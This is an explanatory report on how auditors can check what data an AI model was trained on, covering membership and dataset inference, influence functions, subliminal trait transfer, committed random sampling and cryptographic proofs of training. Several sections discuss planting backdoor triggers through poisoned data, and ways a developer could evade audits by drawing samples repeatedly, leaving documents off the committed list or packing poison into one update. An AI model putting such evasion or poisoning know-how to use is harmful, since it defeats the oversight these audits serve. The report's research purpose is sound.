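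All these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and it is unclear how the results would change with scale. Hayes and colleagues found that larger models were easier to test when the amount of training data stayed fixed, but they found no steady trend when the data grew with the model, which is how developers usually train.

### Why the false positive rate is hard to know

An auditor who sets the threshold with unsuitable texts will get a misleading false positive rate. Many researchers have compared texts from before a model's training cutoff with newer ones, because the model cannot have seen the newer ones. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after the start of 2023. Wang and colleagues recount that a program that counts words, with no access to any model, identified 94.7 per cent of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5 per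 cent of the newer ones. A membership test can therefore succeed on such a benchmark by detecting how old an article is instead of whether the model trained on it.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that better benchmarks would not solve the problem. The false positive rate that matters is how often the test would flag this particular story if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring that rate would mean retraining the model many times without the story, and outsiders have neither the corpus nor the money to do so.

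Testing other texts does not measure the false positive rate for the story itself. Suppose half of all models trained without the story would still predict it well, but none would predict the comparison texts well. The comparison texts would suggest a false positive rate of zero, although the true rate for the story is 50 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also reject comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts. They imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally have picked Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews, news and fan pages about him. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged items that were only similar to ones in the training data, which a developer could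 use to discredit an auditor in court.

A publisher can test whether a model was trained on an article by hiding a random code in it before putting it online, then checking how the model ranks that code against all the others the publisher might have chosen. If the publisher picked the code from 1,000 possibilities and the model never trained on it, the code has at most a 1 per cent chance of ranking in the top ten. Publishers can also build a statistical watermark into their wording. Neither method helps with texts already online without a code or watermark.

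For those, Zhang and colleagues accept as evidence a long passage that the model recites word for word, the kind OpenAI found of leaked benchmark tasks. But auditors often won't be able to get such a recitation. Of the correctly identified texts that Hayes and colleagues checked, even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for a dispute in which one side must prove its case to a judge. An auditor can use weaker evidence, for instance to decide which texts to ask the developer about. A developer willing to train a reference model without the story could answer the question with far less work by searching the corpus for it. Auditors therefore need membership inference most when the developer will not cooperate, which is also when the method's error rate is hardest to establish.

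### Pooling evidence from many texts

Auditors can use dataset inference to look for benchmark leaks and to test whether a model trained on a collection such as a newspaper's archive. They calculate several membership scores for each suspect text and for similar texts that were not in the model's training data. After using part of the data to learn how best to combine the scores, they use the rest to test whether the suspect texts score higher on average than the others.

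Pooling works because random differences between texts tend to cancel out. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, inserting a document raised its score relative to its partner's by 0.022 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.031. The effect is smaller than the noise for one pair, but the average over 13 pairs has a standard error of 0.031/√13, or about 0.009, which is small enough for an 80 per cent chance of detection with a 5 per cent false positive rate. The test needed 87 pairs when it used a weaker reference, the published model from before the stage that they repeated.

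These numbers hold only if the comparison texts are well matched. When the researchers used StackExchange posts as the comparison for 13 scientific papers they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly concluded more than 99.9 per cent of the time that the model had trained on those papers. The papers they did insert had made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general, and adding more texts does not remove that kind of error.

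Even texts by the same author may differ too much for dataset inference to work. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, shuffled one blogger's posts and divided them into groups. They fine-tuned a model on one group, then used dataset inference to compare two others that the model had not seen. In all five versions of the experiment, the method wrongly reported that the model had trained on one of these two groups, probably because each post had its own topic and vocabulary.

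A developer could solve this by setting aside a random part of its data before training and giving it to auditors as a comparison set. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers remove duplicates across all their data before making this split. The auditor would have to trust that the developer had not trained the model on the part set aside.

Most of these tests also need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which some companies do not reveal. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) proposes comparing the model's written responses with those of reference models instead.

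### Using synthetic texts as the comparison set

Zhao and colleagues tried to generate the missing comparison texts. They cut the suspect documents into passages of up to 64 tokens, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a language model on some of them. They split each remaining passage in two and had the fine-tuned model write a new ending for the first half. They used the real endings as the suspect set and the synthetic endings as the comparison set.

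Given a real and a synthetic ending, a classifier ranked them correctly 52 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4 models to paraphrase the texts, the classifier was right 99 per cent of the time, partly because the paraphrases overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover".

Small differences between real and synthetic endings can still cause false accusations, so the researchers trained two classifiers to tell the endings apart. One used only the text, while the other also used membership scores from the model under audit. If the second classifier does significantly better, the researchers conclude that the model trained on the real texts. Without this correction, the method gave a positive result whether or not the model had trained on them.

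On the blog posts, the scores raised the classifier's accuracy from 53.8 to 55.6 per cent when the model had trained on the posts, but only to 53.9 per cent when it had not. At a 5 per cent significance threshold, the method also gave the right answer for all 16 types of text that the researchers tested from the Pile, a large public training corpus. It came close to wrongly identifying four of the 16 sets that the model had not trained on as training data, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09.

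The synthetic method needs plenty of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave the generator only 2,000 documents from each source, the method missed all 16 cases in which the text had been used in training and gave false positives in four of the other 16. Ordinary dataset inference with real comparison texts was right in 28 of the 32. A writer with a few dozen stories would have far too little text for the synthetic method.

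The method also depends on the text-only classifier detecting every relevant difference between the real and synthetic endings. Otherwise the membership scores might help the second classifier for reasons other than the text's use in training. For example, a model trained on reviews that quote a famous novel, but not on the novel itself, might assign higher probability to the real endings than to the synthetic ones. The text-only classifier would not have access to the reviews, so the test could wrongly indicate that the developer had used the novel.

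## Can a behaviour be traced to its cause with only part of the data?

Proving that a developer used a text doesn't show that the text changed how the model behaves. With a random sample, an auditor can estimate the combined influence of a large body of similar documents, but will usually miss a cause that lies in only a few of them. An auditor can also train a small model on the sample. If the small model shows the behaviour, that kind of data is a plausible cause, but if it doesn't, the auditor has learned little. Causes are hardest to find when they lie in data that looks harmless to everyone who reads it.

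### What would have happened otherwise?

Data attribution means estimating how differently a model would have behaved without particular training items. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that the question is incomplete until someone has made three choices: which behaviour to measure, what change to make to the data, and how to train the model after that change. The influence of an item is then

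influence = E[B(model after the change) − B(actual model)]

Here B is the measure of behaviour, and E means an average over the random variation between training runs.

An auditor who wants to know why a chatbot flatters its users could measure the share of its answers that are flattering, or the probability that it assigns to one flattering sentence. To test the effect of a preference comparison, the auditor could delete it or count it twice, then either retrain the model from scratch or briefly continue training the finished one. Li and colleagues computed such effects exactly for a simple image classifier, and found that different choices could produce very different rankings of the same training items.

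The measure of behaviour also mattered when they fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-8B, on science questions. They had poisoned some of the examples so that a trigger would make the model choose a wrong answer in certain contexts. They then ranked all the examples with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training. Poisoned examples made up 95 per cent of the top-ranked twentieth when they measured the model's score for the wrong answer, but only 12 per cent, about the same as with random selection, when they measured how well the model predicted the accompanying explanation.

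Deleting the top tenth of examples in the better ranking and retraining the model cut the trigger's success rate from 81 to about 5 per cent. This is strong evidence that those examples caused the behaviour, but the researchers had the whole fine-tuning dataset to rank and knew which behaviour to look for.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at exercises. Leaving out one exercise could change every later attempt, so an auditor cannot work out what would have happened without that exercise by deleting records from a log of the original run.

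### Influence functions

The direct way to measure an item's effect is to retrain the model without it, but a corpus of ten billion documents would need ten billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, derive the formula for the influence of a training item z on the model's loss for some output q:

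I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L is the loss, and the other terms work as follows:

- ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training item. It lists how much the item's loss would change if each weight rose slightly.
- H, the Hessian, describes how quickly those slopes change as the weights change, averaged over all the training data. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the pull of one item into an estimated shift in the weights. If the rest of the data holds a weight firmly in place, the shift is small.
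- ∇L(q)ᵀ is the gradient for the output. Multiplying by it turns the shift in the weights into a change in the output's loss.
- The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

The result, I, is the rate at which the output's loss changes as the item's weight in training increases. If I is negative, training on the item makes the output more likely. Removing one of n items is like reducing its weight by 1/n, so the loss changes by about −I/n.

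For example, a model might have one weight and 100 training items. If the gradient is 3 for one item and 2 for the output, and H is 4, the item's influence on the output's loss is −(2 × 3)/4, or −1.5. Removing the item would raise that loss by about 1.5/100, or 0.015, making the output slightly less likely.

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best set of weights. Large neural networks have no unique optimum, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. H is also impossible to calculate in full for a large model, since with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries. Methods such as K-FAC replace it with a simpler approximation.

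A random sample could be enough to estimate H, because H is an average over the training data. But an auditor can calculate ∇L(z) only for the documents they have, and needs the model's weights to do it.

### Learning from many retrained models

Some methods retrain the model instead of using a formula. To build a datamodel, for example, a researcher might train 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data, and record each model's training items and behaviour. A regression then estimates how much each item's presence changed the behaviour. Methods based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average the effect of adding an item to many subsets of the data. These methods require far too much computation for a large language model.

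An auditor who removed items from a sample and retrained would also be measuring each item's effect on a model trained only on the sample, which can differ from its effect on the real model. Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 guides to making the same explosive and the sample contains ten. Removing one guide from the sample might weaken the small model's knowledge, but removing one from the corpus would make no difference to the real model.

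Researchers also use retraining to check methods that need less computation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, trained a model on each of 50 random subsets of a dataset. To predict how each model would behave, they added up the influence scores of the items in its subset. They calculated the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' real behaviour. The correlation is 1 if the predictions put the 50 models in the right order, and about 0 if the predicted order is no better than a random one.

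### What limited access to the model costs

The study by Zhang and colleagues covers five situations in which an outsider lacks something that attribution normally requires:

- The outsider knows the model's general design and can query it, but doesn't know details such as its size.
- The outsider knows the general design but cannot query the model.
- The outsider can query the model but doesn't know its design.
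- The outsider knows nothing about the model and cannot query it.
- The outsider knows the full design but cannot afford to train anything.

In the first four situations, the researchers trained a substitute model on the same data and used it to calculate the influence scores. The table shows how well those scores predicted the real model's behaviour when the researchers retrained it.

| Real model | Substitute | Rank correlation |
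|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | Same design and size | 0.32 |
| | Similar design, 1.5% of the size | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18, 2.3 times the size | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer | Same design and size | 0.46 |
| | Same design, half the size | 0.45 |
| | Same design, 1.5 times the size | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | Same design and size | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2, two-thirds of the size | 0.16 |
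| | Same design, 3% of the size | 0.10 |

The substitute model's design usually mattered more than its size. Training the substitute to copy the real model's outputs made little difference, so being able to query the real model helped little here. In the fifth situation, GPT-2 gave about equally accurate scores before and after fine-tuning (0.18 and 0.16).

The losses for GPT-2 look small partly because its accuracy was already low. Even a substitute with the right design and size reached only 0.17, on a dataset of fewer than 5,000 passages.

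None of these substitutes removes the need for the training data. Zhang and colleagues argue that losing access to the training set would do more damage than losing access to the model, because attribution means scoring individual training items. They assume that the outsider has the whole set, so their study doesn't estimate how accurate attribution from a sample or a replica would be.

### How faithful are influence estimates?

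Some of the error in influence estimates comes from using a formula that doesn't match how the developer trained the model. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that follow an item's effect through each later step of training. These methods usually assume a simple rule for updating the weights, but most developers use a more complicated one called AdamW. The study compared the estimates with real training runs that left an item out of one update.

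Matching the formula to AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with a billion parameters. These were the best results, and they came at the lowest learning rates, where each update changes the weights only slightly. At the highest learning rate tested with Llama, the corrected formula reached only 0.28. To get estimates like the better ones, an auditor would need both the data and records of the training run, including the order of the data.

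Even when the correlation is high, the top-ranked items may not resemble the behaviour they explain. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus without the sentences containing a certain kind of grammar or fact. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for things that only the first model had learned.

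The results varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 per cent of the ten most influential sentences contained the same construction. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30 per cent did, while a keyword search found relevant sentences every time. For facts about two named things, such as a country and its capital, at most 35 per cent of the top ten mentioned both. With K-FAC and a model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent mentioned only one.

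Some of those apparent misses may be real causes. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. When the researchers trained a new model without the sentences that mentioned both things in a fact, it still knew about 400 of the 660. It could have learned them from indirect evidence, guessed well, or seen wordings that the filter missed. An auditor who finds a fact stated in a sample therefore can't assume that the model learned it from those sentences.

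To save computing power, Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the full corpus. For the factual tests, they combined every sentence they knew to be relevant with a random sample of the others. An outside auditor with a random sample could not do this, because the relevant sentences are what the auditor is trying to find.

### Adding up influence from a sample

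An auditor may care more about a whole source than about single documents. Suppose a chatbot encourages users' delusions, and the auditor suspects 100,000 pages from one web forum. The auditor has the model's weights and a random 1 per cent sample of the corpus. The auditor can estimate the forum's total influence by adding up the influence scores of the forum pages in the sample and multiplying by 100. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples would equal the true total.

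How useful it is depends on how the influence is spread. In the table, the true total is 1 in each case.

| Spread of the influence | What the auditor would estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 100,000 pages | Close to 1 | 0.03 |
| Evenly over 250 pages | 0 in 8% of samples, otherwise usually between 0.4 and 2 | 0.63 |
| Half in one page, half spread over the rest | About 0.5 in 99% of samples, about 50.5 in the other 1% | 5 |

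In the last case the estimate is still right on average, since 99 per cent of 0.5 plus 1 per cent of 50.5 equals 1. But no single sample gives an estimate near 1. In 99 samples out of 100, the auditor misses the most important page and estimates the forum's influence at half its true value.

The auditor would also get no warning, because the thousand or so sampled pages would all have similar scores and the usual formula would give a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.53. That formula fails when one unseen item dominates the total.

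Adding up scores can also miss the combined effect of several pages, and a bigger sample would not solve this. If two pages are identical, removing only one may change nothing because the model still learns from the other. Each would then have an influence near zero, even if removing both would end the behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues list such group effects among the known weaknesses of measuring influence one item at a time.

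A sample of the training data works best for tracing a behaviour to a diffuse cause, such as a forum where thousands of people reply to delusions with encouragement. It works badly when the cause is concentrated, such as a few poisoned documents or a single faulty grader that the developer used in a million reinforcement learning attempts.

### Retraining a small model

An auditor without the real model's weights can train a small model on the sample and see whether it shows the same behaviour, but the result means little without a control. If the auditor fine-tunes a public model on 10,000 sampled preference comparisons and it starts flattering users, the auditor should fine-tune another copy on 10,000 comparisons from elsewhere. If both copies flatter users equally, the sampled data has no more effect than the other data. A better control might use the same sample with the comparisons in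 which the flattering answer won removed.

If only the first model flatters users, the sampled data is enough to produce the behaviour in that model. The real model may still have learned to flatter from something else, because several parts of the corpus could each be enough to cause it. The auditor would have good reason to ask the developer to retrain a larger model without such comparisons.

Failure has too many possible explanations to clear the data:

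- The sample may have missed the cause, or caught too little of it. A 1 per cent sample of a corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain two or three, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.
- The model may be too small to learn the behaviour.
- The developer may have used a different training method or a different order of stages.

A synthetic replica makes both the presence and the absence of a behaviour harder to interpret. The behaviour might appear because the generator introduced it, or fail to appear because the generator left out the relationship that caused it.

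Small training runs can predict some effects of data on large models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares models with 57 million and 760 million parameters across a range of training datasets. The small models used 175 times less computing power, but the datasets that gave them low losses mostly gave the large models low losses too. The match was closer on some tests than on others, and it varied with the size of the small model. Zhang and colleagues also cite work that used models with 125 million parameters to choose good training data for a model ten times larger.

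This suggests that an auditor could use small models to compare whole sources of data. But loss is an average over many predictions, so a rare but dangerous behaviour might hardly affect it.

The grammar experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues are closer to an audit with a 1 per cent sample. One test measured how often a model preferred correct uses of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negative. A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens chose the correct sentence 86 per cent of the time. A smaller model trained on 68 million tokens, about 1 per cent as many, did so only 34 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the smaller model was right 92 per cent of the time on sentences like "There are few cars". A small run can therefore reproduce some behaviours and not others, and an auditor may not know in advance whether it will reproduce the one they are looking for.

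### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can sometimes pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest, leaving out the instruction about cats. When they asked the student to name its favourite animal, it sometimes said cats.

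Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, they found it for only four animals. They also concluded that the teacher and student had to start from the same base model for the effect to occur.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats changes the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant way, which researchers can approximate by adding a fixed list of values called a steering vector. The change slightly alters the numbers the teacher writes. The student learns to imitate those numbers by making a similar internal change, which then affects its answers about animals.

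*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which hidden triggers, not just harmless traits such as a love of cats, passed between models in this way. Developers also train new models on the outputs of old ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, although this transfer may be weak if the models do not share a base model.

Training data can pass on a preference without containing model-written text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects comparisons from an existing preference dataset. The method keeps those in which a model told to love owls favours the preferred answer more strongly than it does without that instruction. Training on the selected comparisons can pass on the love of owls, even though nobody has altered the records.

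### Does the effect depend on the fine-tuning method?

Nief and colleagues argued in 2026 that subliminal learning is mostly a by-product of LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves the model's original weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

The rank r controls how many independent directions the change can take, and α controls its size. The researchers found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

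A student model's preference also depended on its system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question. One student named wolves as its favourite animal 50 per cent of the time with its usual system prompt, 20 per cent with a prompt telling it that it was ChatGPT, and 13 per cent with no system prompt. Before training, the model had named wolves 9 per cent of the time.

Feng and colleagues replied in November 2026 that the first finding came from using the same learning rate at every rank. When they chose the best rate for each rank, the effect fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3 per cent of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats.

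The extra sequences had to be new. High-rank students that made 40 training passes over the same 10,000 sequences learned the preference less well than students that made two passes over 26,000 different ones.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that fine-tuning all of a small model's weights also produced the effect. The claim that subliminal learning depends on LoRA is therefore wrong, but LoRA produces it with much less data. The finding about context is still a useful warning, because an auditor who tests a student model with the wrong system prompt could miss the trait.

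### What hidden traits mean for reading a sample

Reading a random sample would not reveal a trait hidden in numbers, because the reader would have no way to recognise its cause. The sample would contain a proportionate share of that cause, since it is spread over many records, unlike a handful of poisoned documents.

Training a model on the sample might reveal the trait if the auditor can start from the same base model and has enough data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of subliminal learning usually need tens of thousands of examples. A 1 per cent sample of 500,000 sequences would contain only 5,000. If the auditor copied the developer's method and fine-tuned all the weights, the trait would probably not appear, even though the developer's model had acquired it. The auditor would have a better chance with low-rank LoRA and a range of learning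 rates.

Attribution methods don't depend on reading the data, so they could in principle find the responsible records. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested them on three models with three animals each. For a Qwen model and dogs, the 30 per cent of sequences that EK-FAC, a relative of K-FAC, ranked highest produced the whole effect. The ranking worked less well for elephants. In three of the nine combinations of model and animal, it did not reliably separate influential sequences from the rest. The researchers could not explain the differences. They also had to name the animal before scoring any sequences, and an auditor might not know which trait to look for.

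A student's weights may reveal more than its training data. Amjith and colleagues worked out which words were favoured by the changes LoRA had made to their students' weights. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that did not appear in their test images. Students picked up the teacher's topic more reliably than its attitude. Students of a teacher that hated cats named cats as an animal they loved 39 per cent of the time, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats.

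Some training methods pass on traits through information that a sample of text would leave out. In one experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student model generated its own text and learned from the probabilities that the teacher model assigned to each possible next token. The student acquired the teacher's preference for an animal even though the researchers had screened the text for references to it. An auditor who received only the text would not have the probabilities, which carried the trait.

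### What happens when another model regenerates the data

A hidden trait can weaken when a replica is made with a different model, so failing to find the trait in the replica would not show that the original lacks it. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), Tang and colleagues compared students trained on numbers from a biased teacher with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control, typically by 35 percentage points. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo model, only 14 per cent did, typically by 2.5 points.

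But some traits can persist even when the training data is only a crude imitation of the original. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training sequences with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher model began its answers with each number. This data still produced 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect in Pythia models, compared with 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. They note that earlier researchers largely removed the effect in bigger models by shuffling the numbers between answers. A replica that preserves simple frequencies might therefore reproduce most of a trait or almost none of it, and nobody can yet predict which.

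The model that makes the replica can also add a trait of its own. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes student models trained on paraphrases written by a model with a hidden preference. Although the paraphrases kept the meaning of the original sentences, two of the five traits tested passed strongly to the students, and two more passed weakly. The experiment did not cover students from a different model family than the paraphrasing model.

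If a model trained on a synthetic replica of a dataset behaves oddly, the auditor would need to rule out the generator as the cause. One way is to have the same generator imitate a dataset known to be harmless, train a second copy of the model on the result, and check whether that copy behaves the same way.

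## How can an auditor check a sample, or query the corpus without receiving it?

A supposedly random sample is good evidence only if the developer really drew it at random. Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, found that a company can release an unrepresentative sample that makes its decisions look fair, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. An auditor can guard against this by having the developer commit to the corpus before a random number is used to select the records. Alternatively, someone can run the auditor's questions on the data where it is stored. The US Census Bureau does this for researchers, but AI developers have hardly gone beyond pilots, and they can usually refuse questions they don't like.

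### Letting a random number choose the records

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, describe a procedure called NoCherry. Applied to a training corpus, it would work like this:

1. The developer mixes a secret random value into each document and computes a hash, or short code, of the result. Without the secret value, anyone with a copy of a text could hash it and look for a match.
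2. The developer signs the full list of hashes and sends it to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. The servers never receive the documents.
3. A public network releases a new random number every three seconds. Several organisations run it together, and nobody can predict or choose the number unless enough of them collude. The number released two rounds after the developer signs the list selects the sample.
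4. Software combines this number with the list and each document's hash, which gives every document a score that nobody could have known in advance. Documents that score below a cut-off, which depends on the sampling fraction, go into the sample.
5. The developer hands over the selected documents and their secret values. The auditor hashes them again, checks them against the list, and repeats step 4 to confirm that these are the right documents.

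The developer cannot replace a selected document with a harmless one, because the new text would have a different hash. If the developer withholds the document, the auditor counts it as a failure, since the auditor knows from the number which hashes were selected.

A dishonest developer could still commit to the same corpus many times, using new secret values each time, and show the auditor only the sample that looks best. If a corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, one honest 1 per cent sample has an 8 per cent chance of missing them all. If the developer secretly draws ten samples, the chance that at least one contains none of them rises to 57 per cent. To prevent this, Karamuk and colleagues have the two sides agree on a name for the audit in advance. An honest server registers only one list under each name, and the auditor asks the servers afterwards which list they registered. This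 protects the auditor as long as at least one of the required servers is honest.

The list's size is a practical obstacle. It takes up about 67 bytes per document, or 670 gigabytes for ten billion documents, and under the current design the developer has only two to five seconds to get it to every server. Using a later random number would allow more time. The developer could also condense the list into a single hash, a change that Karamuk and colleagues leave for future work. So far they have tested NoCherry only with servers on their own machines.

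### What the commitment leaves unproved

NoCherry shows that the sample came from the list, but the list may not match the data the developer trained the model on. The developer could leave the 250 poisoned documents off the list, and then no sample would contain them. It could also pad the list with harmless documents it never used, which would make dangerous ones look rarer than they are.

An auditor can sometimes catch an omission using outside knowledge. If the model recites a long passage from an obscure text, the auditor can ask the developer to show where it is on the list. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes earlier research based on a similar idea, in which auditors who already know something about the right answer can detect manipulation if the company doesn't know exactly what they know. But this can expose only omissions that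 the auditor has evidence of. To rule out others, the auditor needs proof that training on the listed data produced the model's weights.

### Proofs of training data

The obvious way to verify what data a model was trained on is to repeat the whole training run, but that would require as much computation as the original. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a scheme intended to require less. The developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The auditor then runs three kinds of check.

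First, the developer must derive the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character in the dataset would completely change the order, so a developer can't easily invent a second dataset that fits the same saved models.

The auditor also tests each saved model on a small share of the data that the developer claims to have just used. Models predict text unusually well soon after training on it, but this effect fades. If a saved model doesn't predict the claimed data unusually well, the developer probably trained it on something else. Finally, the auditor can repeat a few suspicious stretches of training and compare the results.

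Testing 1 per cent of the data in this way would take about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting the repeated stretches of training. The experiments used language models with up to a billion parameters. In one, the researchers secretly added code from GitHub, equal to 5 per cent of the declared data, to a single stretch of training. The weights changed by a suspicious amount during that stretch, and repeating it exposed the addition.

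But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition of data to a few stretches of training would go undetected, so the method cannot yet detect a backdoor or a single copyrighted work. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model produces the data during training. And the auditor has to see the data, weights and code, which developers want to avoid. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests running such checks on a group of computers that both sides trust. These computers would have no outside connection and keep no data afterwards, and the auditor would hold only hashes.

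*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records much more of the training run. Each time training updates the weights, the software stores a hash of the data used and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also repeats a random selection of updates to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Auditors can later check the record for particular pieces of data. The software lengthened training by at most 19 per cent for a model with 2 billion parameters.

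Liu and Sharma report that software repeating 1 per cent of updates was almost certain to detect undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model. Their tests spread that data evenly over the run. The chance of catching a false record follows the same formula as the chance of drawing a poisoned document, so it is 92 per cent if 250 updates are false but only 1 per cent if one is. A developer who could fit all the poison into a single update would probably escape detection.

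Their fast version also assumes that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on its own computers. A hash matches only exact text, so searching the record for a benchmark question would not find a paraphrase of it.

### Zero-knowledge audits

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the private data used in it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, an auditing system built on such proofs. The developer publishes hashes of the data and the final weights, with a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor then sends a program, and the developer runs it on the same data and weights and returns the answer with a second proof.

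In principle, this closes the gap left by a committed sample. It could also cover all four audit questions, because the program can be almost anything. To check for a copyrighted picture, the researchers compared it with every image in a training set of 1,020 flower photographs, which cost $108, or about 10 cents per image. To study cause and effect, they trained a small film recommender twice under different conditions and generated proofs of both runs, for $8,456.

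These were tiny models. If checking a text document also cost 10 cents, an audit of ten billion documents would cost $1 billion. Proving the training is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps that Choi and colleagues used to train a small language model would take about six months, even if each step were no harder to prove than the classifier's. Liu and Sharma cite a 2026 paper by Peigné, Nguyen and Wang with a more optimistic title, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

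In Liang and colleagues' method, the developer proves only how well the finished model predicts some test texts, which avoids the computation needed to prove its training. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer cannot adjust the model after seeing them. Proving the main calculations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But the proof doesn't involve the training data, so it offers only indirect evidence about the corpus, such as an unusually low loss on a text that the auditor suspects was in it.

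Fine-tuning may be a better place to start. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that training only a small add-on to the model, as LoRA does, leaves less to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a way to prove, without revealing the examples, that they all came from a committed dataset and that the mix respected a quota, such as a maximum share for one language. An auditor could use this to check how common a type of data is in the stages of training where a small amount has the most effect. The proof relies on labels attached to the examples, so it would not detect a wrong label.

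A proof of this kind doesn't make the data safe. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues point out that ZKAudit doesn't protect against poisoning. If the committed corpus contains poisoned documents, the developer can truthfully prove that it trained the model on them. To detect those documents, someone still has to write a program that recognises them.

### Validation and verification servers

Auditors who trust whoever runs their code can avoid most of this overhead. The US Census Bureau has such an arrangement for the SIPP Synthetic Beta, its artificial file of Americans' earnings, in which many relationships between variables are too weak. The bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* explains the procedure. A researcher applies with a short project description and a list of variables, and the bureau approves the application if the file contains the necessary data. The researcher then downloads the synthetic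 files, develops an analysis in one of two standard statistics programs, and fixes the code until it runs without errors.

To get results from the confidential file, the researcher sends the code and a memo describing the output. Census staff run the code on the file, check whether the results could reveal anything about a person, and email the output they approve. This is free and can take as little as seven working days, but it takes longer if the code fails or the results depend on too few people. The bureau accepts code only twice a month and limits the amount of output per project. It strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic data without first checking them against the confidential file in this way.

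Stanley and Totty, who have worked on the service, say that staff vetted and ran the code by hand, and that the design would be hard to extend to many more users. They suggest automating some of the work, for example by having researchers package their code with everything it needs to run.

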